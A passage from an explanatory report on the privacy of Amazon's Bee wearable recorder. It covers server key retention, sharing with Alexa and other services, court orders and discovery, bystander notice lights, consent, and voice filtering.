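Even so, TAKE did not satisfy the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In *Cold TAKE*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) called it at best a "speed bump" on the way to the full video and well short of the privacy people should demand from such cameras. Part of this criticism applies to Bee, whose servers also hold keys, and for seven times as long. But Ring lets customers choose end-to-end encryption if they give up the smart features. Bee would need models that run on the phone to offer a comparable option, because its recorders would be of little use without summaries.

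### Apple's approach, and others

The best-known system of this type is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. A talk published by AI Engineer, whose speaker does not represent Apple, describes its main requirements. Like Bee, Apple uses attestation and a public log. Its servers are also stateless, so they keep nothing after processing a request. The system is supposed to be non-targetable, meaning an attacker cannot steer a particular person's requests to a compromised server.

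Bee gave up the first of these properties on purpose. Korshakov wants an agent with a lasting memory, which a server that keeps nothing after each request cannot provide. He also wanted to spare the phone's battery. These are real advantages, but they come with the seven-day window. A more cautious design could have the phone send the lunch transcript, wait for the summary and leave no key behind, but Bee would then do nothing while the phone was off.

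Korshakov did not discuss whether someone could target a particular user. Bee's servers store a lasting archive for each user and need the matching key to open it, so some part of the system must link each key to its archive. That would probably make it easier to target one user's data at Bee than at Apple.

| System | When servers can read the content | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud service, such as Descript | At any time | The company's policies |
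| Ring with TAKE | For up to 24 hours | A white paper |
| Bee | For up to seven days after the phone last supplied the key | Entries in a public log |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | While they answer a request | A public log and the software itself |
| Ring with end-to-end encryption | Never | Ring's published description |

Several other companies have taken up the same idea. 1Password, which makes a password manager, describes its protected servers as a way to extend end-to-end encryption into the cloud, a looser use of the term than Ring's. *Private AI* (Sun and Guzzo, 2026) presents Private Verifiable Compute, a TikTok system for AI features that use sensitive data. Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of Signal, has started an AI chatbot called Confer. The Freedom of the Press Foundation reports that Confer creates and keeps its key on the user's device, and that people with the necessary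 skills can check the code that is running.

Bee's general approach is now fairly standard, but Bee differs from the strongest similar systems in how long it keeps the key and how little it has published.

### What an outsider can check

Anyone can see in the Sigstore log that Bee has recorded a piece of software. A capable researcher could reverse-engineer the phone app to see whether it performs the attestation and which signing keys it accepts. With their own device and account, researchers could also examine the certificate that a Bee server presents, which contains the attestation and the proof from the log. These checks could show that Bee's servers run the software Bee has recorded, but not what that software does with a transcript.

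That requires somebody to read the code. Apple publishes the software images of its Private Cloud Compute servers so that researchers can inspect them. Kerner reported that Cohere, a Canadian AI company that sells a confidential service to businesses, plans to release the complete software that serves its models so that independent auditors can confirm that it does not log, export or leak data. Korshakov announced no such release for Bee. He called the attestation method too complicated for a short talk and said that Bee would publish the details "at some point".

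Amazon's explainer on Bee Private Compute is a start, but Amazon does not seem to have followed it with a specification that would let an expert test the protocol. Bee's own documentation has, if anything, become thinner. The web address Bee used for its privacy and security information now leads to questions and answers about the price and features of Bee Pro, with nothing about encryption. This may just be a careless change to the website.

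Korshakov said that Bee works with "very high-profile" audit companies "all the time" and can give them any software image or data it has ever deployed, so that they can trace a fault to the release that caused it. This is good practice, and better than auditing only the current version. But Bee does not publish the audit material, and Korshakov named neither the firms nor any of their findings. Customers cannot tell whether an auditor examined how the model servers handle readable text or only the 20,000 lines that check attestations. The friend at lunch, who doesn't have the app, has even less information.

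## Where do the transcripts go when the user shares them or a court demands them?

Amazon promises that only the customer can read a transcript, except for data the customer chooses to share. Neither Amazon nor Bee appears to have defined sharing, but connecting Bee to another service or exporting the text almost certainly counts. A court can also force customers to hand over text they never chose to share.

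### What each connection takes out of Bee

The app connections and the desktop app come with Bee Pro, and the user has to set up each one. The developer tools, which Bee does not list in its plan comparison, need a separate login.

| Route | What leaves Bee | Who can read it afterwards | What disconnecting deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa+ | Summaries, insights and to-dos, at least when the user asks for them | Amazon's Alexa service, and anyone who hears the answer | Amazon has not said |
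| Amazon.com | Enough to choose products; Amazon has not said what else | Amazon's shop | Amazon has not said |
| Gmail, Google Calendar, Outlook | Emails and invitations based on conversations | Google or Microsoft, and the recipients | Nothing already sent; Bee has not said what happens to drafts |
| Desktop app | Text shown on a computer | Anyone using the unlocked computer | Bee has not said whether copies stay on the computer |
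| Developer tools | Transcripts, summaries, facts, to-dos, insights and locations | Anyone who can open the files, and any service that receives them | Nothing already exported |

### Alexa+ and the Amazon shop

Bee suggests that users ask Alexa+, the current version of Amazon's voice assistant, "What are my Bee insights from yesterday?" Alexa must receive the text of an insight to read it aloud. Amazon has not explained whether Alexa fetches one item for each question or copies everything in advance. If it fetches one at a time, Alexa would receive insights about a recorded dinner only if the user asked about it.

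Amazon's rules for ordinary Alexa requests are much looser than its promises for Bee. *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* explains that customers can have recordings and transcripts of their requests deleted automatically after 3 or 18 months. If they choose to save no recordings, Amazon still keeps transcripts for 30 days after their last request in a chat. Amazon also trains its models on these exchanges, and people review what it calls "an extremely small sample" of them.

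The reviewers check Alexa's answers as well as customers' questions. If the same rules apply to Bee, a reviewer could read a summary of what a friend told the user. Amazon does not mention Bee in these rules and may treat it differently. Amazon warns that after a customer deletes a request, it may keep related records, such as the actions Alexa took, and may continue using systems it has trained on the data.

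The closest comparison is the Oura ring, which measures sleep and heart rate. When a customer links one to Alexa+, Amazon stores the measurements in its cloud and uses them to personalize and improve its services, according to Amazon's *Manage Your Oura Experience on Alexa+*. In that document, Amazon promises only that unlinking stops further sharing, while Oura tells customers that unlinking deletes their Oura health data. Amazon does not appear to have promised Bee users even that unlinking stops further sharing. It also has not explained whether a flatmate could ask the kitchen speaker for the user's Bee summaries.

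The shop connection is harder to assess. In its launch announcement, Amazon describes it as a way to "surface items you mention" on the Amazon homepage and in Bee's apps. Bee describes it more broadly, as using "insights from your life" to suggest things the user might need, and those insights could draw on months of conversation rather than the mention of a product.

To recommend a sweetener, the shop needs at least a signal that sweetener is a good suggestion for this customer. It might receive nothing else if Bee's own software picks the product and sends only the result, but Amazon has not published enough to tell. If the customer buys the sweetener, the purchase creates an ordinary shopping record, which would presumably remain after the customer disconnects Bee.

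Customers can view and edit the personal details behind their recommendations on their About You page. Amazon says it personalizes using purchases, product reviews, lists, searches and conversations with its shopping assistant, but it doesn't mention Bee. A user could connect Bee and watch whether new details appear, but a friend whose remark produced one would have no such page to check.

### Email, calendars and the desktop app

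Most of the data in these connections flows into Bee, which reads the user's email to find follow-ups and the calendar for context. But Bee also writes emails and creates invitations based on what people said. According to Amazon's January post, it can draft the email, create the invite and "handle it for you", so it is unclear whether the user approves every message before it is sent.

An email sent through Gmail is on Google's servers and in the recipient's inbox, where Bee's encryption no longer protects it. On a work account, the employer's administrators can often read it too. If Bee wrongly attributed a remark to the friend, the mistake can now reach people who have never heard of Bee.

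The desktop app creates a similar risk on a work laptop, where the employer's monitoring or backup software may capture whatever is on the screen. Bee does not seem to have documented whether the app stores text on the computer or whether signing out removes it.

### Export through the developer tools

Bee's developer tools let the user export nearly everything. According to Bee, the user unlocks Developer Mode by tapping the version number in the iPhone app five times, then installs a program on a computer and logs in. A single command then copies the archive to the computer as plain text files.

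The sample files in Bee's *Full Sync Command* include transcripts that label each speaker, facts the user has not yet confirmed, and email summaries. A sample daily summary lists places with map coordinates to five decimal places, a precision of about a metre, though a phone's location is usually less accurate than that.

Deleting a conversation in Bee does not delete the exported copy. Each time Bee's export program runs, it downloads new and changed conversations but keeps the files for deleted ones. To get an export without them, the user has to export everything again into a new folder and presumably delete the old one by hand. Bee's instructions also include a shortcut for saving the export to Dropbox, so a user who followed them could delete a friend's confession from Bee without realizing that a copy remains in Dropbox.

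A further command gives an AI assistant access. Bee's *MCP* describes how to let Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's Codex search conversations, read transcripts and look up facts, "with your data staying on your machine". The data does stay on the machine as it passes from Bee's program to the assistant's, but these assistants normally run their models on their makers' servers, so when Claude reads a transcript to answer a question, the text goes to Anthropic. The user can disconnect the assistant with another command, which stops future access but does not erase what the assistant has already read.

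Some users have automated the sharing of their transcripts. One program on GitHub, *bee-agent*, stores every Bee transcript, sorts the contents into categories such as work and health, and copies them to three places. It can also send iMessages and Telegram messages at the user's spoken command.

*Bee CLI* (2026), a skills.sh listing in a directory of add-ons for AI agents, reproduces Bee's instructions for those agents. The instructions warn that transcripts include "private conversations never intended to be recorded or shared" and tell agents not to forward the data unless the user explicitly asks. They also describe the data as end-to-end encrypted and unreadable to Bee's servers, which contradicts Korshakov's account of servers that hold the key and process readable text.

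### A friend's diagnosis

Suppose a user has connected Alexa+ and Amazon.com but exported nothing. At dinner on Friday, a friend mentions being recently diagnosed with type 2 diabetes and says nobody at work knows. The user offers to bake a sugar-free cake for the following Sunday.

Bee summarises the conversation as usual and may suggest a to-do about the cake. On Saturday morning the user asks Alexa on the kitchen speaker for yesterday's insights. Amazon has documented that Alexa can answer this question, and that it normally sends a recording of a request to the cloud and transcribes it. The request contains nothing about the friend, but the answer may include the diagnosis, and anyone in the kitchen can hear it.

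The documented connection to the shop could also put sugar-free baking ingredients on the user's Amazon homepage, where a partner who shares the account might see them.

The remaining steps are possible, but Amazon has not confirmed them for Bee. Amazon might keep Alexa's answer, and a reviewer might read it. The diagnosis could also reach Amazon's shop through Alexa, because Amazon says what customers share with Alexa informs their shopping. Amazon might then attribute the diabetes to the user, since the user's shopping profile has no place for the friend. If Bee put Sunday's meal in a calendar the user had linked to Alexa, an Echo speaker could announce it. Amazon's *Manage Your Calendar with Alexa+* describes such announcements for customers who opt in.

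On Monday the friend has second thoughts and asks the user to delete everything. The user can delete the conversation in Bee, clear the Alexa history and look through About You. That is a lot to ask of the user, who still could not be sure that Amazon had no other record of the diagnosis.

### An order to Amazon

A court order to Amazon might produce very little readable text if the user has kept everything inside Bee. The U.S. Stored Communications Act limits what companies may disclose from customers' stored communications. Police generally need a warrant for the contents, and a private party in a lawsuit generally cannot get them from the company. The law probably covers Bee's archive, but no court appears to have ruled on that.

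Police with a warrant could get the encrypted text and any account records Amazon can read, such as the customer's name and payment details. The text would be unreadable without the key, but prosecutors might ask a court to make Amazon use the copy of the key that Bee's servers hold for up to seven days. Amazon could object that it would have to write and approve new software to get the text out.

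US law on such requests is unsettled. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order requiring Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI found another way into the phone before the courts resolved the dispute.

Amazon would have a weaker objection if the user had sent the same text to Alexa, because Amazon can read Alexa's records without any new software. When police in Arkansas sought recordings from an Echo speaker in a murder investigation, Amazon at first resisted, then handed them over in 2017 after the defendant agreed. A user who connects Bee to Alexa may give police a second, readable source for the same conversation.

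Courts can also order a company to stop deleting data. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had deleted themselves. News publishers had brought the copyright case that led to the order, and most of those users were not involved in it. The requirement ended for new conversations that September.

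A similar order could require Amazon to keep encrypted transcripts that Bee users thought they had erased. Amazon might be unable to read them, but a user's phone could still have the key.

### An order to the user

Somebody suing the user can simply ask the user for the transcripts. Under the federal rules for civil lawsuits, each side must produce relevant documents in its "possession, custody, or control" when the other side properly requests them. Encryption doesn't remove this duty, because the user can open the app and read the text. A user who is not part of the lawsuit can also receive a subpoena.

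After the hotel dispute, Siegler doubted that Bee's summary would count in court. Siegler may be right about a trial, but a party can often demand a document during discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, even if the judge would not admit it later.

A user can object that a request is too broad or that searching would cost too much, but the second objection is harder to sustain with Bee because its archive is easy to search. In a divorce, a spouse's lawyer might ask for every conversation about money and for Bee's insights about the marriage. The results could include the friend's diagnosis if it came up in the same conversation. A judge can restrict who sees such material, but somebody has to ask for the restriction, and the friend may not know about the lawsuit.

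The friend could benefit from the same rules. If the friend's employer found out about the diabetes and fired them, the friend might subpoena the user's record of what was said about the job.

Police can instead seek a warrant for the user's phone. If the phone is locked, they may try to make the user reveal the passcode. US courts disagree about when the constitutional right against self-incrimination prevents that.

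Handing over a transcript can also reveal that the user recorded someone illegally. Damages under California's wiretap law can reach $5,000 per violation, according to *AI Transcription Tools Under Scrutiny* (2026), a warning to organizations from the law firm Goodwin.

### Evidence the user must keep

A person who reasonably expects a lawsuit has to preserve relevant evidence, even before anybody files one. This duty conflicts with Bee's automatic deletion. If a contractor threatens to sue a free-plan user ten days after a disputed conversation, the user has about four days to save the summary before Bee deletes it.

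Subscribing to Bee Pro before the 14-day limit expires might save a summary, but Bee does not appear to have explained whether upgrading keeps existing summaries for longer. It also has not explained what happens to older conversations when somebody cancels Pro and returns to the 14-day limit. Saving a copy outside Bee straight away is the safest way to keep the summary, but Bee's encryption won't protect that copy.

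Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic evidence because it did not take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the evidence cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The most severe penalties, such as telling the jury to assume that the missing text was unfavourable, require a finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of it. A forgotten Dropbox export could spare a careless user penalties under the rule by replacing the lost text, but it could also reveal that a user deleted the original on purpose.

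The duty to preserve evidence can override a bystander's request for privacy. Once a dispute is likely, a user who deletes an embarrassing but relevant conversation at a friend's request may be destroying evidence.

If Bee has already deleted the audio when the dispute arises, the user has no recording to preserve. But a user who keeps the device running after being threatened with a lawsuit will keep creating text about the dispute, and the other side can ask for that too.

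### Conversations with lawyers

Attorney–client privilege lets a client keep confidential discussions with a lawyer out of court. The client can lose that protection by letting an outsider listen or by passing the advice on. A user who wears a Frontier to a lawyer's office therefore risks losing the privilege. The size of that risk depends on whether a court treats Bee as an outsider or as something closer to an encrypted notebook.

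Courts have only begun to answer such questions. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that privilege did not protect documents that a fraud defendant had created with Claude and later shared with his lawyers. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect what users typed and disclose it to the authorities. The defendant's lawyers had also not told him to use Claude.

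A Bee user would have a better argument, because the conversation itself would be with a lawyer and Amazon promises that it cannot read the transcript. That argument weakens if the user lets Alexa read out the summary. It weakens further if the user connects Claude and asks it to assess the lawyer's advice, which is close to what happened in *Heppner*.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, also from February 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a woman representing herself hand over her exchanges with ChatGPT. The judge relied on a separate protection for material prepared for a lawsuit. A person usually loses that protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent or making it likely that an opponent will get it, so sharing it with a software company is less likely to end the protection. Bee's transcript of an ordinary dinner would not qualify, because nobody prepared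 it for a lawsuit.

Lawyers who use these recorders also have professional duties. The New York City Bar Association's Formal Opinion 2025-6 advised lawyers to get a client's consent before using AI to record and transcribe their conversations.

Even if a court accepts that the transcript is privileged, Bee may have copied the legal advice elsewhere. A meeting about a divorce could produce a to-do about bank statements, a stored fact about the user's plans and a line in a daily summary. The user's lawyer would have to check all of these as well as the transcript before handing anything to the other side, which is much harder than switching the device off before the meeting.

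## How do bystanders find out about the recorder, and have they then consented?

Only the user can switch a Bee off before a private conversation, which takes one press of a button. A bystander who wants it off must first know it is there. To let bystanders know, Amazon provides a light on the device and a prompt that reminds the user to ask permission.

### What the light can show

Amazon does not seem to have published the colour or brightness of the Frontier's light, or how far away people can see it, so the older Pioneer is the best guide. Bee says the Pioneer's light is green during recording and off otherwise. BGR noted that it isn't immediately visible, especially on the wrist. A sleeve or the edge of a table would hide it completely.

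People who see the light still have to know what it means, and Bee has changed its meaning. In July 2025 the light glowed red only when the user had muted the device, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon acquires a wearable company whose product is always listening*, so an unlit Pioneer could be listening. Today an unlit one should be off. The light also flashes blue-green while the Pioneer pairs with a phone, according to Bee's *Pioneer Hardware Interactions*.

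Amazon sets a stricter standard for products with Alexa built in. Its *AVS UX Attention System* requires the light that shows the microphone is off to be red, to serve no other purpose, and to be visible at a glance from anywhere within the product's expected voice range. By that standard, a Bee's light would have to be visible from every seat where the device can pick up speech, which is too much to expect of a small light on a wrist. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Alexa rule covers a light that reassures customers that the microphone is off. But those customers already know about the speaker, so a person who has never heard of Bee needs a clearer signal than they do.

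Meta has put more effort into the light on its smart glasses. Meta designed the light only to inform other people, tested its brightness for daytime use, and made the glasses disable the camera if they detect that someone has covered the light. A German privacy agency still criticised it as hard to see, particularly outdoors and in direct sun, according to TechRadar's *Testing confirms Meta Glasses' new firmware fixes the 'covering the light' exploit*. Amazon does not appear to have announced a similar safeguard for the Frontier, and copying Meta's would be awkward because long sleeves would stop the wristband from working for much of the winter. Fieldy's *LED System Manual* describes a setting that turns the recording light off.

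The Eclipse attaches to the back of a phone, so it is hidden underneath when the user lays the phone face up on a table. Amazon's own example of using the Eclipse is a phone call, where the person at the other end couldn't see a light on the recorder at all.

EFF, the digital rights group that criticised Ring's encryption, notes that it is often obvious when someone takes out a phone and points its camera at another person. Bystanders may not get that cue from a sound recorder, because it doesn't have to be pointed at anyone.

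### Do people notice and understand recording lights?

Nobody appears to have tested how many people notice a Bee's light. In the closest experiment, *Somebody's Watching Me?* (2015), Portnoff and colleagues found that fewer than half of the people working on a laptop noticed its webcam light come on. Hardly any of the people doing a task away from the screen noticed it. A lunch guest has no particular reason to look at the user's wrist, and so may be closer to the second group.

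More recently, *Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed opinions of camera glasses in mainland China. In the survey, 293 people answered as bystanders and 232 current or potential users answered as wearers. Each considered six situations, such as a street, a meeting room, a hospital and a gym. Everyone first saw photographs showing where the glasses' lights are, with an explanation of what they signal.

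| Opinion about lights on camera glasses | Bystanders | Wearers |
|---|---|---|
| The light is sufficient | 41.3% | 35.3% |
| It is too small and easy to overlook | 41.6% | 43.1% |
| It is invisible in bright surroundings | 38.6% | 34.1% |
| It means nothing to people who don't know the device | 37.5% | 43.5% |
| The wearer can cover it on purpose | 41.3% | 30.6% |
| A sound alert would help | 71.7% | 58.6% |
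| A notification on the bystander's phone would help | 41.3% | 24.6% |
| The wearer should tell people | 34.5% | 59.7% |

Most people in both groups thought the light was not enough, even though they had just learned how it works, and strangers in a café would know less. The sample was highly educated, and people may feel differently about microphones than about cameras, so these percentages don't apply directly to Bee. But any small light can be hard to see, especially in sunlight, and bystanders may not know what it means.

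The last row of the table shows that wearers liked the idea of users telling people about the recorder much more than bystanders did. This is awkward for Amazon, which relies on users to do so. The survey doesn't establish why bystanders liked it less, but they may doubt that wearers will bother, or they may dislike having to refuse someone face to face.

Sound was the most popular alternative, and it would suit the Frontier in some ways. A short tone at the start could alert people who can't see the user's wrist, including a blind friend. But someone who sits down ten minutes later would miss it, a deaf guest might never hear it, and a tone that repeated every few minutes would be irritating at dinner. Wang and colleagues found the same conflict in a second study, in which ten pairs, each with a researcher or designer and an experienced wearer, assessed twelve privacy tools. Tools that informed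 bystanders better tended to disrupt the occasion more.

Bystanders were also more worried than wearers, averaging 5.07 against 4.59 on a seven-point scale. Wearers who knew the glasses better were less concerned, but bystanders' concern was high regardless of how well they knew the glasses. The survey didn't follow anyone over time, so perhaps less anxious people are more likely to buy the glasses. Either way, an experienced user may be a poor judge of whether a friend would want to know.

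Takhshid (2024), in *Wearable AI, Bystander Notice, and the Question of Privacy Frictions*, attributes the end of Google Glass partly to the privacy complaints it provoked. A research review in *The Pen* (2026) adds that uncertainty about whether a device is recording can make wearers uneasy as well as bystanders. A clearer signal might therefore benefit users too, since their friends could tell when the Bee is off.

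### What the permission prompt covers

Amazon promises a prompt about "call participants", which, taken literally, does not cover in-person conversations such as one over lunch. But Amazon introduces the promise with "As with all Bee devices", and the Frontier is mainly for in-person conversations. It is therefore reasonable to guess that the prompt appears at the start of every recording but mentions only calls, though Amazon has not confirmed this.

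For conversations in a room, the clearest instruction is in a user guide, where Bee asks people in shared spaces to "respect others by not recording without their permission". This is good advice, but a user can own a Bee without ever reading it. Before its sale to Amazon, Bee had indicated that it would go much further and record only the voices of people who had consented, according to eWeek, which cited TechCrunch.

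Amazon also hasn't said whether the user can dismiss the prompt or whether Bee keeps a record of the answer. The Frontier has no screen, so the prompt presumably appears on the phone. A user who presses the wristband's button while the phone is in a coat pocket may not see the prompt until the conversation is over. The device will have captured the whole conversation by then unless Bee waits for a reply before it starts processing, and Amazon hasn't described any such delay.

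Another problem is that the prompt comes when a recording starts, so a user who follows it may ask the friend for permission with the microphones already on. The transcript might then contain proof that the friend agreed, or it might contain the friend's refusal along with whatever the friend said before it.

One prompt can also cover hours of recording. If the user starts the Frontier at breakfast and the house never falls silent long enough to trigger the automatic stop, a neighbour who drops in at eleven is recorded without the user getting a new prompt. Users who choose a longer silence period will probably see fewer prompts, even though they record more people.

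Microsoft's *Manage call recording on the client* explains that an organisation using Teams, a program for online meetings, can require explicit consent from everyone on a call before Teams records them. Teams can do this because all the participants are already using compatible software, but the friend at lunch has no Bee app through which to consent. The survey *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes the consent tools in one line of research as mainly for the device's user, and treats negotiation with bystanders as a separate design problem.

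Other makers of recorders also leave it to their customers to tell bystanders and get their consent, though Limitless states this duty more firmly than Bee does. Liou's *How to Ask for Consent and Let Others Know You Are Recording*, a Limitless help article, says users must notify everyone they want to record and get their consent first, and warns that the recorder's light isn't enough. But a rule in a help article is hard to enforce. In Santa Clara University's *This Always-Recording AI Microphone Will Make Your Coworkers Hate You*, the ethicist Irina Raicu objected to reports that Limitless's "consent mode" for new voices was off by default.

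### Four people who might agree

A person consents to a recording in the ordinary moral sense if they know what they are agreeing to, can refuse without serious consequences, and can change their mind later. Recording laws define consent in their own ways and sometimes require less. How well Bee's notices meet the ordinary standard depends largely on who the bystander is.

Consent is easiest to get from the *friend at lunch*. The user can say, "My Bee is on, is that all right?" and the friend can say no with only slight awkwardness. But the question doesn't explain what the Bee keeps or connects to, and a friend who imagines a voice memo that disappears has not agreed to a searchable transcript, a stored fact about their job search or a connection to Alexa. It would help if the user added, "It deletes the sound but keeps the text, and I can delete that if you like." The friend could then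 withdraw consent later, but only by asking the user to delete the text.

It is also unclear how long such permission lasts. Asking at every lunch would become tiresome, so close friends would probably settle on a standing agreement, which seems fine for ordinary lunches. But if a friend turns up in tears one day, the user ought to ask again or switch the device off, because the friend agreed to the recording of a different kind of conversation.

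An *employee whose manager wears a Bee* may know exactly what it does and still have little choice, because refusing might look like having something to hide and the manager writes the performance reviews. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 35 percent of bystanders said they would passively accept recording in a meeting room, compared with 10 to 15 percent in the other situations. The researchers suggest that workplace dynamics discourage resistance, though some participants may have considered meetings normal to record. The scenario involved colleagues, and fear of the consequences would probably be stronger with a boss. A manager who wants consent could leave the Bee off unless the employee asks for it, and then share the transcript.

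A child may understand that a bracelet listens without understanding that an adult could search the text ten years later. Parents can reasonably decide for their own young children, as they do about photographs. The parents of a visiting eight-year-old are somewhere else, so the user would have to ask them when arranging the visit, and few people will think of that. Even a parent's permission should probably expire at some point, because a sixteen-year-old might object strongly to a parent's archive of everything they said at eight, and Bee Pro puts no time limit on storage.

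The *stranger at the next table* meets none of the conditions. The user is unlikely to walk over and explain the device, and the stranger probably can't see its light. Someone who talks loudly in a restaurant accepts the risk that other diners will overhear, but they can look around to judge that risk and lower their voice if someone seems to be listening, which they can't do for a microphone they don't know about. The recording often does less harm because the user probably doesn't know who the stranger is, but it still isn't consensual.

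Because getting written consent from every bystander is impractical, Takhshid proposes a compromise. Makers of wearable recorders would have to build in "privacy frictions", noticeable steps that alert bystanders, and the law would then presume that bystanders consent unless they object. A 2009 bill in the US Congress would similarly have required phone cameras to make an audible shutter sound, but it wasn't adopted. Takhshid argues that a duty to alert bystanders is necessary because ordinary privacy notices are written for customers and don't commit the manufacturer to anything towards other people.

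This would be a clear improvement on a light hidden under a sleeve, but it treats silence as agreement, and silence is weak evidence of agreement. In the Chinese survey, 26 to 51 percent of bystanders said they would ask a wearer to stop recording, depending on the situation, while 52 to 80 percent said they would avoid the camera. Many people who object would apparently move away without a word, and avoiding a microphone means leaving or saying less. Takhshid acknowledges that a notice cannot amount to true consent to everything a device might do with the data. The proposal also excludes people who are present only by chance, such as a stranger at the next table.

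### Remembering without asking

If it is acceptable to remember a conversation or write it down later without asking permission, a defender of Bee can fairly ask why a more reliable record should need consent. The friend at lunch expects the user to remember the news about the job, and might be hurt if the user forgot. The user could write it all in a diary that evening without telling anyone, and some people can repeat long conversations almost word for word without warning their friends first. The friend might even be better off with Bee, because a user with a good record is less likely to misquote them.

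This argument is convincing for the uses in Amazon's advertising. An attentive listener would write down the name of a book or the arrival time of a flight, and the person who mentioned it would be glad. The argument becomes less convincing as the record becomes more complete.

A friend who complains about her sister for ten minutes can expect the user to remember the gist but forget the cruellest sentence, which a full transcript would include. Written notes are selective too, because the user has to choose what to write down, and hardly anyone would choose 20,500 words a day. A notebook is also usually visible during a conversation, so the friend can say "don't write that down" before the user writes it.

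With search, a user in the middle of an argument could look up everything a friend has said about money over three years of lunches and read out the contradictions. A diarist could do this too, but only with a very thorough diary and many hours to read through it. People usually need a reminder to recall old remarks, and most of what they forget is trivial or unkind.

Analysis is harder to assess, because people constantly draw conclusions about one another. A brother may notice that his sister sounds low before she mentions it. But he notices because he is paying attention to her, whereas Bee's software can analyze everyone the user talks to and record conclusions the user never thought to look for. In an earlier interview with Magid, *Wearing a device that listens to everything you say and hear*, Sutin said that Bee's summaries focused on what the owner said and used other people's speech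 only as context. The system may have changed since then. Siegler found that the new device picked up relatives' "wants and needs" as well as their names. This would help the user choose birthday presents, but it also means the device keeps notes on each relative. Siegler called it both creepy and awesome.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* helps explain why these differences matter. In this theory, privacy depends on whether information moves in keeping with the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, rather than on whether the information is secret. Takhshid quotes Nissenbaum's 2004 article, which describes two sorts of norm, covering "information appropriateness and distribution". The first sort covers what people may reveal in a setting, and the second covers where that information may go afterwards. For example, a patient properly tells a doctor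 about an illness, but the doctor violates the second sort of norm by telling the patient's employer.

It is appropriate for a friend to tell the user about a new diagnosis over dinner, and the usual norms of friendship let the user remember it, worry about it and perhaps mention it to a partner. They don't obviously let the user put it in a permanent archive that software searches for patterns, particularly if the friend doesn't know the archive exists. At a project meeting, everyone expects somebody to take minutes, and an accurate summary of who agreed to do what improves those minutes. Using a Bee can therefore be acceptable in the meeting but a breach of trust at dinner. Even at work, The Ethics Centre's *Should your AI notetaker be in the room* warns, routine note-taking raises questions of consent, agency and privacy once a machine does it.

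Norms change. People got used to answering machines, and in a few years they may assume that their friends keep transcripts. Nissenbaum's theory favors existing norms by default, but a new practice can replace them if it better serves the purposes and values of the setting. Bee could probably pass that test for meetings, but it seems doubtful for friendship, because people confide more freely when they don't have to phrase every sentence for the record.

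Bee's user guide recommends summarising the main points of a conversation aloud afterwards, and leaving voice notes when alone. A user who did only this would keep much of the benefit without recording anyone else. The result would be much like a diary. It would still include a friend's news, but in the user's words and only if the user thought it worth keeping. Many users would find this less convenient than a recorder that runs all day, and some couldn't do it at all.

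### Users who need the record

Someone who forgets a conversation within the hour can't summarise it afterwards. Sutin told Magid that several people with memory problems, including some who had had a stroke, had written to Bee about how much it helped them. Bee's website quotes an equally grateful customer with a hearing impairment. Bee has an obvious interest in repeating such stories, and they are weaker evidence than a trial, but there is little reason to doubt them. The comparison with ordinary memory looks different for these users because the recorder gives them something close to what most people already have.

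*Accessibility Is Not an Excuse to Forgo Privacy* (Berkeley Technology Law Journal, 2023) raises the concern that in most US states, someone wearing a recording pendant could legally record a person who thought it was just a necklace. The writer, who has a disability that can make typing painful, also expected such a pendant to be life-changing.

People with different disabilities need different records. A person who is hard of hearing mainly needs a friend's words while the friend is speaking. Live captions would deliver those words to the person the friend meant them for, which fits Nissenbaum's norms almost perfectly, and nobody would need to keep the captions afterwards. Bee emphasizes summaries, so it is not ideal for this. A person with poor memory needs the record later, perhaps for months, so the free plan's 14 days may be too short. Neither person obviously needs software to look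 for trends in a friend's moods.

Asking permission is also harder for these users. Someone who explains the device to every pharmacist, neighbour and bus driver has to disclose a disability several times a day, and a refusal leaves them without help that other people don't need. That is a good reason for bystanders to say yes, and for users to ask family and close friends once instead of every time. It is a weaker reason for not telling people at all, because most friends who hear "I wear this because I forget things" will agree at once, and a pharmacist who would rather not be recorded can write the instructions down.

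## Could a recorder leave out people who have not agreed?

A recorder that automatically left other people out would help the stranger at the next table, whom the user will never ask for consent. It would also spare a user with a poor memory from explaining the device several times a day.

Bee's founders once suggested that their recorder already more or less left other people out. *I tried a new AI wearable at CES 2025* (Android Authority, 2025) reports that they said Bee "only records you", because the owner trains the software on their own voice and two microphones help to isolate it. They also described a stricter setting that ignores all other voices. The first claim can't have been literally true, because the same article suggests asking Bee's chatbot, "What did Maria tell me to wear to the party tonight?", which it could hardly answer without a record of what Maria said. The founders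 probably meant that the software focused on the owner's voice.

### How a voice filter works

Bee does not appear to have explained how its stricter setting worked, but a filter like this usually has four steps.

1. Software separates the speakers by cutting the audio into stretches in which, ideally, only one person talks.
2. A neural network computes a voiceprint for each stretch, typically a list of a few hundred numbers. Two stretches of the same voice should produce similar lists.
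3. The software compares each voiceprint with those of enrolled voices, the ones it has learned to recognise, and gives each comparison a similarity score.
4. If the best score is above a chosen threshold, the software keeps the stretch and transcribes it. Otherwise it discards the sound.

Enrolling a voice takes a fair amount of speech. Omi, which makes another wearable recorder, asks users to talk for about 90 to 100 seconds. The Limitless pendant starts labelling a person's voice automatically once it has 20 seconds of their labelled speech, as Liou explains in *Troubleshoot & Improve Transcripts, Summaries & Saved Voices*.

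The first step is already difficult when people talk over each other, as at a lively lunch. If a friend interrupts the user, the same stretch of audio contains both voices, and a simple filter must keep both or remove both.

### What the errors add up to

Suppose a device picks up 400 utterances by its user and 500 by other people in a day. If its filter wrongly keeps 2 percent of the other people's utterances and wrongly drops 5 percent of the user's, the transcript will include 10 utterances by other people and omit 20 by the user. At that rate, the device would keep 3,650 utterances by other people in a year. Most would be harmless, such as "Yeah, exactly," but one could reveal a medical diagnosis.

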